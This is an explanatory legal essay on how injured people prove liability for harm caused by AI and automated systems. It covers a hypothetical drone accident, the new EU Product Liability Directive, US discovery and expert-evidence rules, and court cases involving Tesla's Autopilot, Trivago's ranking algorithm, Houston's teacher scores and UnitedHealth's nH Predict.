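Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three legal routes to compensation. In a negligence claim, the parents must show that a company owed the child a duty of care, that it was less careful than the law requires, and that its carelessness caused the injury. In a product liability claim, they don't have to show carelessness, but they must show that the drone was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. Under strict liability, a person who uses something dangerous for their own purposes pays whenever the danger leads to harm. German law, for instance, makes the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, strictly liable for injuries it causes.

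The parents can prove the damage with hospital records, but the system's opacity makes the other elements of their claim harder to prove. If they suspect that the manufacturer trained the obstacle detector on mislabelled images, then in negligence they would have to find those images, show that a careful company would have corrected them, and show that the drone would then have avoided the child. Lawyers call the last step the "but-for" test, because the parents must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's error. In a product liability claim, the parents would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to connect a defect to the injury.

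A claim against the delivery company may need much less evidence about the software. In Fernández Llorca and colleagues' example, the operator must check before each flight that the weather, light, parcel and landing spot are within the manufacturer's limits. If a nearby weather station recorded wind above the limit at take-off, the parents can prove carelessness without examining the drone. They would still have to show that the wind contributed to the failed landing. Their case would be weaker if the wind rose only after take-off.

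### The drone case, log by log

Fernández Llorca and colleagues then ask what an expert could prove with access to the inputs, outputs and internal states of the drone's perception system for the minutes before and during the accident, and to the documents needed to interpret them. If the child is missing from the drone's list of moving obstacles, the parents can present this as evidence of a defect or carelessness, and a court may be willing to presume that the defect or carelessness caused the injury.

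If the child is on the list, the expert has to find out why the drone hit her anyway. To reconstruct the descent, the expert needs records of the wind and light the drone measured, its height and position, the path it planned, and the target and actual speed of each rotor. These records might show, for instance, that the planner kept to the same path after the child appeared, or that it commanded a climb but the rotors responded too late. Either finding would support the claim without an account of the network's parameters.

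The reconstruction fails if the records are missing or unreadable. The perception system may pass its results to the planner in a form that no expert can interpret, and a drone run by a single network has no intermediate results. The expert can then establish that the light was poor and the wind was strong, but not which of them caused the failure. The camera images may still show that the child was plainly visible, which would help the parents. But if someone jammed the sensors or fed them false signals, even the images are unreliable, and the expert will struggle to identify the attacker.

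Even a readable log can leave the cause in dispute. In another of the study's examples, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby's pushchair parked in front of an advertisement with similar colours. The expert finds that the pushchair is missing from the robot's list of objects. The raw sensor data look normal, so jamming is unlikely. This may amount to *prima facie* evidence, which is enough to win unless the other side rebuts it. But the defendant could respond that the pushchair's brake was off and that it rolled suddenly into the robot.

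One possible cause of that accident, an update to the vision software, is easier to test. The supplier had made the update to reduce false alarms, and it raised the confidence score the software needed to treat something as an obstacle. An expert with both versions could run them on the same sensor data and check whether the old one would have stopped the robot. The result would largely answer the but-for question, although nobody would know why the network had given the pushchair such a low score.

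The cases are hypothetical, so they show where a claim can fail but not how often claims fail. They also assume a defendant who cooperates and a claimant who can pay an expert. The study's conclusion that the law should lighten the victim's burden therefore seems, if anything, cautious.

### The new European law on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, lightens that burden. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers earlier products, including any drone already in service on that date.

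The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable if the software is defective.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The injured child can claim. Financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough, so a company whose bank account an AI agent has emptied cannot claim, and neither can an applicant whom a biased system refuses a loan.

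The parents also do not have to know whether the obstacle detector or the flight controller failed, because the drone's manufacturer is liable for any defective component it built in. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Courts have yet to decide whether a software version counts as a series. If it does, one successful claim could help every later victim of the same version.

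### What a missing or unreadable explanation costs

Under Article 9 of the Directive, the parents must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an easily understandable form. According to the recitals, the duty also covers documents that the manufacturer must create by compiling or classifying evidence it has.

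A manufacturer might therefore have to turn raw logs into a readable timeline. It is less clear that a court could use Article 9 to make the manufacturer run new tests, such as repeating the landing with a taller child. The parents' own expert might have to run them, and would need a working copy of the software.

Article 10 keeps the traditional rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but it lists situations in which the court must presume some of these facts unless the defendant disproves them.

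| The manufacturer's position | What the court presumes | What the parents must still show |
|---|---|---|
| It fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | Causal link |
| It sold the drone without logging equipment that the law required | Defect | The breach of that requirement, and the causal link |
| It discloses readable logs that prove a defect | Causal link, if the injury is typical of that defect | That the injury is typical |
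| It discloses logs, but proof remains excessively difficult | Defect, causal link or both | That whatever the court is to presume is likely |
| It no longer has the logs | Nothing on that ground alone | Defect and causal link, perhaps with help from the rule on excessive difficulty |

The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A drone that fell out of the sky would probably qualify too. If a drone hit a child who had run underneath it, however, the manufacturer could argue that this was not an obvious malfunction.

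The rule on excessive difficulty matters most for learned systems. The recitals list machine learning as one reason a case may be too complex to prove in the usual way. They also mention causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The parents would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but would not have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the system cause it. A manufacturer therefore cannot defeat the claim simply by handing over millions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

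The parents still have to show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", a word the Directive does not define. The recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. In Ireland, where civil claimants already need only show that a fact is more probable than not, the change may help them less.

If the parents succeed, the manufacturer has to disprove what the court has presumed, and it may need an explanation to do so. It could show from the flight log that the child ran under the drone half a second before impact, too late for any drone to stop. This would be a good answer, and it would require accurate timing but no analysis of the network. If the log shows that the child was visible for five seconds, the manufacturer has the much harder task of identifying some other cause, and its inability to explain its own system now counts against it.

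The scheme is weak where evidence has been lost. The disclosure duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not apply to logs that the company has already deleted. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the parents have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The Directive leaves penalties for breaching the disclosure duty to national law, so in some countries a company that deletes its logs early may do better than one that keeps them and refuses to hand them over.

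### Defences

Article 11 lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. The drone's maker therefore cannot blame last month's update if it supplied the update itself. The maker also remains fully liable if a defect and a third party's act together caused the injury, as when a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the drone defective.

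A manufacturer can also rely on the "development risk" defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was sold or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

People can discover a defect without explaining it, so a manufacturer cannot establish that a fault was undiscoverable just by arguing that nobody can yet explain how large neural networks reach their outputs. If a few dozen trial landings near child-sized dummies in poor light would have revealed the problem, the defect was discoverable. The defence that nobody could have found the fault is more plausible when the fault appears only in a rare combination of conditions that no reasonable programme of tests would have covered. The recitals also state that a manufacturer who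 designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

### The abandoned law on fault

The Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Under it, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and could have presumed a breach of duty if the company refused. If the claimant proved fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the system's output, provided this was reasonably likely. In the drone case, that presumption would have linked the mislabelled images to the system's failure to detect the child. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

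The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted the rules to cover AI testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before.

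Kokalari and Virkkunen have a point about the number of rules, but the AI Act is a poor substitute for a liability law because it gives injured people no claim for compensation, and many of its duties do not apply yet. The Product Liability Directive leaves the gaps that van Sparrentak described. It doesn't compensate companies, and a developer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If a model under test broke into another company's computers, the victim would have to rely on national law and would usually have to prove fault without the presumptions in the abandoned proposal.

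### Discovery and expert evidence in the United States

American claimants have wider access to evidence. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side obtains evidence from the other, the federal rules let them request any relevant material that is not privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. The parents could demand the drone's logs and training records and the manufacturer's internal emails. They could also ask to inspect and test the drone itself, and could require the manufacturer to send a witness prepared to testify about what the company knows or can reasonably find out.

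Claimants can get much of the material for an explanation through discovery, but they usually still have to prove the case. In many states, someone who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For a neural network, this could mean proposing a different network or set of training data, at considerable expense. Many states also let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that ordinarily happens only because of a defect. This helps claimants who can rule out other causes.

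Federal courts are more cautious about penalising the loss of electronic evidence than a refusal to disclose. If a company fails to take reasonable steps to keep data it should have preserved for a lawsuit, the judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell the jury to presume the data were unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. A drone maker whose system automatically overwrote the flight log might avoid that presumption.

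An expert who explains the failure must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, and the opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has stated expressly that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, how often it is wrong and whether other specialists accept it.

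Through these questions, Rule 702 favours explanations that someone can test over ones that merely look convincing. The questions are hard to answer for an expert who relies on one of the many post-hoc explanation methods, which produce an account of an output without changing the model. Such an expert might present a coloured image suggesting that the network's output depended on a hedge rather than on the child. The manufacturer's lawyer would ask how often such images are right about this kind of network. An expert who ran the same software on the recorded landing, with the child made slightly larger, could give a more direct answer if the reconstruction was accurate.

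Proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability conditions that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. Suppose the manufacturer's software produces a reconstruction showing that no drone could have avoided the child, and an employee with no expertise in the software presents it in court. The reconstruction would have to meet the Rule 702 conditions. The rule could therefore stop the manufacturer from defending the drone with the output of another opaque system, although it would not require the manufacturer to explain the drone itself.

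The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the Supreme Court adopts it and Congress does not block it. Until then, judges must assess such evidence under the existing rules, including one on whether a process produces an accurate result.

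### The risks of explaining early

A manufacturer may gain a lot by explaining an accident quickly. If it can show within days that the delivery company ignored the wind limit, the regulator may let other drones keep flying, and the parents may sue the delivery company instead. If the manufacturer itself made the mistake, explaining it honestly may lead to a cheaper settlement. However, its lawyers will often advise it to wait.

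A company's explanation of a failure may become evidence against it. In American courts, a claimant can generally use a company's own statements against it, including an employee's statements about matters within the scope of their job. CrowdStrike's public analysis of its 2024 failure is the kind of document a claimant would want to quote. The risk is greater with a machine-learning system because the first explanation is often a guess. If a manufacturer blames the training images in May and the flight controller in September, the claimant's lawyer can read both statements to the jury.

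The law protects repairs better than explanations. Under the American rules, a claimant generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the improvement. The European Directive prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better version or an update came later, but has no equivalent rule for the accompanying explanation. A manufacturer may therefore feel safer updating its software than explaining what was wrong with it.

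Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client, creates another problem. American law also protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, so the manufacturer cannot hide a flight log by sending it to its lawyers. It may cover the engineers' analysis of the log, but not if the manufacturer would have produced the same analysis for ordinary business reasons. For that reason, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

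A company can also lose the protection by sharing the analysis. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a regulator can no longer withhold it from private claimants. Some companies therefore run two investigations, one for the engineers and one for the lawyers. This may protect the legal advice, but the engineers may then write less down, which would leave later investigators with fewer records.

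Trade secrets cause fewer difficulties than companies sometimes suggest. American judges can limit who sees a secret and forbid its use outside the case. Under the European Directive, courts can restrict access to documents and hearings or release edited versions. These measures let an expert examine a model's weights without giving them to a competitor. They are less help to a parent who wants to understand the result, because the expert may not be free to tell the parent everything.

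A manufacturer's safest course is usually to preserve everything, release the sequence of events early, and label any statement about the cause as provisional. That would serve regulators reasonably well, but if the court requires the parents to prove the cause, it leaves them waiting for the part of the explanation they most need.

### How much explanation a fair trial needs

Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, argues that presumptions are the wrong remedy and that courts should rely less on them and more on proof. A fair trial gives both sides access to the evidence and an equal opportunity to debate it. He reasons that in a dispute about harm from an AI system, the parties cannot debate the cause without knowing how the system produced the particular output at issue.

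His main example is a lending system that learns to reject people from certain neighbourhoods and so discriminates against ethnic minorities. A court might presume that the lender is responsible because it kept poor records, even though the discrimination was caused by the system's use of home addresses, not by the poor records. Similarly, if a drone maker withholds a log and the court presumes a defect, the parents may win without anyone learning why the drone failed.

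Grozdanovski adds that defendants need explanations too. A company that did not design the system may be unable to rebut a presumption because it does not understand the system either. He was writing about the 2022 proposals, and the final Directive partly addresses his concern by letting defendants request evidence from claimants. But the drone maker will not learn from the child's medical records why an obstacle detector it bought from a supplier failed, and the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties.

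Grozdanovski's criticism of the presumptions is stronger for discrimination than for physical injury. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the rejected borrowers, and a discrimination claim often depends on which factors the system used, while the child's claim depends on whether the drone was safe enough. The Directive also lets the parents prove the actual cause if they can. Grozdanovski acknowledges that explanation methods are not completely faithful to the models they describe. If a fair trial always required a faithful account of the system, a claimant could lose simply because no such account existed.

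Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger use what each party has to prove to work out what explanations a court needs (*A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, section "Explanations for Lawyers"). A claim against the producer may need evidence that a sensor failed or that the company did not train the system for the place where it was used, and perhaps the failure rate of the whole fleet. A claim against the user may depend on what the user knew and whether they could have intervened, so courts may also need to see the explanations that the system or its producer gave the user before and during the accident.

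The paper concludes that a court will not always need to know exactly what happened inside the system. It may be enough to establish whether the producer tested the system adequately for its environment and marketed it responsibly. The paper argues that a producer should not be able to defend itself by saying that nobody knows what happened because the system is AI, and should have to explain how it dealt with the unpredictability. The paper reasons from legal requirements and earlier research, not from a survey of lawyers, but the requirements it lists match the drone case well.

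Proof of poor testing does not by itself prove causation, since a well-tested drone might also have hit the child. Failure rates can help to close this gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone fails to avoid a running child in 6% of trial landings in poor light, while a reasonably safe drone would fail in 2%. If *p₁* is the first rate and *p₀* the second, the share of failures that the safer drone would have avoided is at least

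(*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁* = (6 − 2) / 6 = 2/3.

Even if the safer drone failed only in landings where this one also failed, it would have avoided four of every six accidents. A court applying the "more probable than not" standard could accept this as proof of causation without any explanation of the network. The calculation depends on trials that resemble the accident and on agreement about how safe a drone ought to be. Grozdanovski would object that it describes drones in general. He writes that people in a dispute over a Tesla want to know why the car turned the wrong way in their case and do not need statistics about the fleet.

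Strict liability avoids even this calculation. The German keeper of the drone would pay for the child's injury because the drone hit her, and her parents would not need to prove a defect. That is probably the best rule for them. But Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that an operator who has paid will probably try to recover the money from the manufacturer or a component supplier, and may then have to prove a defect or fault. The explanation is then needed in a dispute between companies, which are more likely than the parents to have the logs and the money for experts. If the companies settle privately, the public may never learn what went wrong with the drone.

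## Court cases in which an automated decision had to be explained

Few disputes over automated decisions leave a detailed public record, but four court cases did. They involved a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, a hotel-ranking algorithm in Australia, a scoring system that Houston's schools used against teachers, and a program that an American health insurer allegedly used to deny care. Only the Tesla case involves a physical accident like the drone's. In all four, the people challenging the system had to establish what it did, while the company that ran or supplied it held most of the evidence.

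### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph, although Autopilot would have held it to 45 mph on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

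Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, alleging that the car had failed to warn McGee and that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for. They wanted the "collision snapshot", a package of data that the car compiles after a crash. Tesla can turn a snapshot into a video of what the car detected and how it responded.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the dispute over this data. The claimants began asking for it in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and some log data but no snapshot. It had searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the claimants obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered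 the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a hacker known as greentheonly took only minutes to recover the data from a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. The data had been marked for deletion, and he also found confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla had earlier proposed switching on the original computer to see what it held. Greentheonly objected strongly because starting the computer could trigger automatic updates and destroy the evidence.

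Electrek (2025) reports that Alan Moore, the claimants' accident-reconstruction engineer, testified at the trial that Tesla had all of this data within minutes of the crash. A member of Tesla's Autopilot team testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the central copy. Judge Beth Bloom had ruled in April 2025 that the evidence did not show that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed data. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the claimants' costs of recovering and testing the snapshot. She refused to treat the alleged defect as proven, partly because the claimants' experts still had three months to use the data before trial.

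The recovered data gave a good record of events. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path through the place where the couple were standing. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. The claimants argued that the radar had detected the Tahoe more than 350 feet away, which would have left nearly four seconds. According to the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car also detected a stop sign and the edge of the road, but it sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, as both sides agreed, but the car provided no reason for the shutdown.

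It was less clear why the car did not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled emergency braking, and Moore never firmly concluded that the brakes should have engaged. The claimants also had trouble proving what would have happened without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another of their experts, conceded that she could only speculate about whether McGee would still have been holding his phone.

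The jury had better evidence about how Tesla managed a careless driver. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road. Jurors could judge these decisions without knowing how Tesla's neural networks processed an image.

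In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

How much the snapshot contributed to this result is uncertain. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that McGee had time to react. The claimants' lawyer argued from the same video that the car should have warned him. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over access to the data had probably affected the verdict significantly, although Tesla's motion after the trial called the dispute irrelevant. Failing to produce the log may therefore have hurt Tesla more than the log's contents would have.

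Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla and objects to the size of the punitive award and any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counted only the compensation Tesla owes. These arguments concern what Tesla should have built and how much it should pay, so the appeal may not clarify what a company has to explain after a crash.

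### ACCC v. Trivago

Trivago runs a website that compares hotel prices. For each hotel, it displayed one booking site's offer more prominently than the rest, in green. Each booking site bid the fee it would pay Trivago when a user clicked on its offer. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued Trivago in 2018, arguing that it led people to believe the green offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best, when the bids strongly influenced which offer appeared in green.

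*Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), in which the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal, describes how two computer experts analysed Trivago's ranking of offers. They agreed that the algorithm scored each offer and highlighted the one with the highest score, but disagreed about how much each input counted.

Victor Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, had data from three dates and four cities but at first lacked some of the weights, the numbers that set each input's influence on the score. He therefore reverse-engineered the score from the data and found that price had the most influence, followed by the bid. He also trained a second model to predict which offer Trivago would highlight. In that model, the bid had a relative importance of 53–59% and price about 1%.

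David Parkes, a Harvard professor whom Trivago called as a witness, had access to the weights in Trivago's algorithm. He adjusted the algorithm's inputs and measured how this affected which offer it chose. By his method, price had a relative importance of 46–60% and the bid 34–45%.

The trial judge saw no need to choose between the methods, because he thought they answered different questions. Bajanov's second model concerned what had distinguished the winning offers in listings that actually appeared, while Parkes's tests concerned what would happen if somebody changed an input. Both answers could be right, so the large gap between them did not necessarily mean that the second model had misrepresented the original, as Rudin warns can happen. In 63% of listings, the highlighted offer was priced within 1% of the cheapest, so price probably did little to separate the offers, even though a large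 change in price would have mattered a great deal.

The judge needed to know only that the bid was a very significant factor, and even Trivago's expert ranked it second. That ranking also undermined Trivago's own account, which, according to Travel Weekly, described payments from advertisers as the fourth or fifth most important factor. The experts also agreed that the highlighted offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings, and that differences in bids explained the choice of a more expensive offer more than any other factor did.

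Trivago called none of its own staff as witnesses, which weakened its defence. One of the algorithm's inputs depended heavily on a score that Trivago described as measuring the quality of a booking site's landing page. Neither expert could examine how the company calculated this score, and the judge would not accept the description without evidence. Parkes also suggested that a high bid indirectly indicated a better offer, such as one with free breakfast or free cancellation. The judge rejected this because the experts could not see how booking sites set their bids.

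In April 2022 the court fined Trivago A$44.7 million. Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022), in *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?*, find the case encouraging because the ACCC's expert produced compelling evidence without full access to the system, and the court's disclosure rules protected Trivago's intellectual property. But they warn that such analysis requires deep expertise and will probably be expensive.

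The Trivago case is less encouraging for the parents of the child hit by the drone. Bajanov had the company's data and written descriptions of its code, though not full access, and he worked for a regulator that could afford a long case. Trivago's algorithm also had about a dozen inputs with clear meanings, such as price and bid, which an expert could change one at a time, unlike the pixels from a drone's camera.

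### Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District

Houston's school district could not explain its scores because it did not have the necessary information either. Between 2011 and 2015 it rated teachers partly by a statistical model from the software company SAS, called the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). The model compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the average progress across Texas. Each teacher then received an index:

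index = EVAAS score / standard error of the score

The standard error measures how uncertain the score is. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of the next few years, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued, arguing that nobody could contest a dismissal without the algorithm and data needed to check the score. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the results.

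Correcting an error would also have been difficult. The district told teachers that recalculating one score would require paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everybody else's score. In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the federal court in Houston concluded that a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify her own.

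Judge Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned their dismissals. A general description of the laboratory's methods was not an adequate substitute for retesting. Judge Smith thought the same reasoning applied to teachers. The district had given them guides to how EVAAS worked, but these did not let a teacher check whether SAS had calculated her score correctly. Small errors mattered because an index of −2.01 put a teacher in a lower category than −1.99.

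The judge ruled only that the claim about unfair procedure could go to trial. He rejected the teachers' argument that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, because one of their own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Full access to the software might therefore have confirmed that SAS had followed its formula without proving that a dismissed teacher was bad at her job.

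He also wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm prevents people from defending their jobs, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact, so he did not think SAS should have to publish its code. A public employer can then either give people a way to check their scores or stop using the scores to dismiss them. American lenders face a similar choice when they cannot identify their reasons for refusing credit.

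The district settled in October 2017, before trial. It agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them, according to a union press release reproduced by Ravitch (2017). The national teachers' union, the AFT, reported that the district would also pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The case would not directly help the drone victim's parents, because the constitutional right the teachers relied on applies to public bodies, not private manufacturers.

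### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Patients and patients' estates have sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth and naviHealth, a company it acquired. They allege that the companies used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for care that patients needed after leaving hospital. A company spokesperson has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's).

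The surviving claims are mainly for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, so the court must determine whether people or software made the decisions. The patients may not have to prove that the program's predictions were wrong.

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with only the named patients' cases, but the court refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also identify the program's developers and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and produce the board's records about the program. The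 order also covers documents about the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and about how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care.

The judge refused to order disclosure of the program's source code, rules and data, or of the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. That seems sensible for this dispute, because if a manager told staff by email to follow the program's predictions, that email could be far more useful to the patients than the code. But if a patient claimed that the program had wrongly predicted her recovery, an expert would probably need the program's rules and data.

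UnitedHealth says it did not use nH Predict before July 2019, but the order covers documents from as early as 2017 so that the patients can compare its practices before and after. Judge Elkins cited a US Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This finding makes the patients' allegation more plausible but does not prove that the program caused the increase. A stricter policy or new staff incentives could have had the same effect, so the documents about staff may be as important as those about the software.

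Disclosure has been slow. Hilton (2026) reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the judge initially allowed 21 days, then gave UnitedHealth until 29 April to produce tens of thousands of documents. UnitedHealth obtained another extension in May. Later that month, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August, the patients' lawyers opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Nearly three years after the case began, the parties were still arguing about preliminary matters.

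### What the courts relied on

| Case | Most useful evidence | Access to the system's workings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Crash data, and records of the driver's earlier inattention | The main arguments did not depend on it | $243 million verdict, under appeal |
| Trivago | Experts' tests using the company's data | Substantial for both experts, complete for neither | A$44.7 million penalty |
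| Houston | The teachers' expert's failure to reproduce the scores | Limited access for the expert, none for teachers or the district | Settlement restricting use of the scores |
| UnitedHealth | Documents about design, oversight and staff, if they support the claim | Court refused access to code, rules and data | Undecided |

None of these courts needed an account of how a neural network's parameters produced an output. This gives only limited support to Doshi-Velez and colleagues' view of how much a court needs to know, because the Trivago and Houston cases involved scoring formulas and the UnitedHealth case is about who made the decision. Tesla's system did use neural networks, but the jury reached its verdict even though the experts had not settled why the car failed to brake. A case that depended on why such a system failed would be a harder test of that view.

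Access to records affected whether a decision could be explained more than the system's complexity did. Tesla's software was probably the most complex of the four, yet anyone with the right file could learn much of what the car had detected within a few minutes. EVAAS was much simpler, but no teacher could check a score because SAS kept the code and data secret.

The courts also differed in how they responded when a company failed to provide an explanation. Judge Bloom made Tesla pay for the delay but left the jury to decide whether the car was defective. The Australian judge disregarded a description that Trivago had not proved. In Houston, the teachers based their claim on being unable to check the scores.

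### The cases that nobody sees

These four cases are not a representative sample, because most disputes settle. Thadani and Siddiqui report that by August 2025 Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases before trial. Angulo and the Benavides family said they had turned down a large confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done. If they had accepted, few people would have heard about the missing snapshot.

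Tesla has continued to settle since losing that case. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. Tesla reached a confidential settlement in September 2026, before a jury could hear the case. It had settled another case in June, over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving software.

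Part of the explanation may stay secret even when a case goes to trial. The experts on Trivago's algorithm testified in a closed courtroom, and the published judgment leaves out some details, such as the minimum bid. Judge Bloom's order about Tesla's missing data was originally sealed.

Published cases probably overstate how often an outsider can explain a system. The claimants who got furthest included a national regulator, a large union, and families who refused a settlement and found a skilled hacker. Most injured people have fewer resources. The hacker, known as greentheonly, says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

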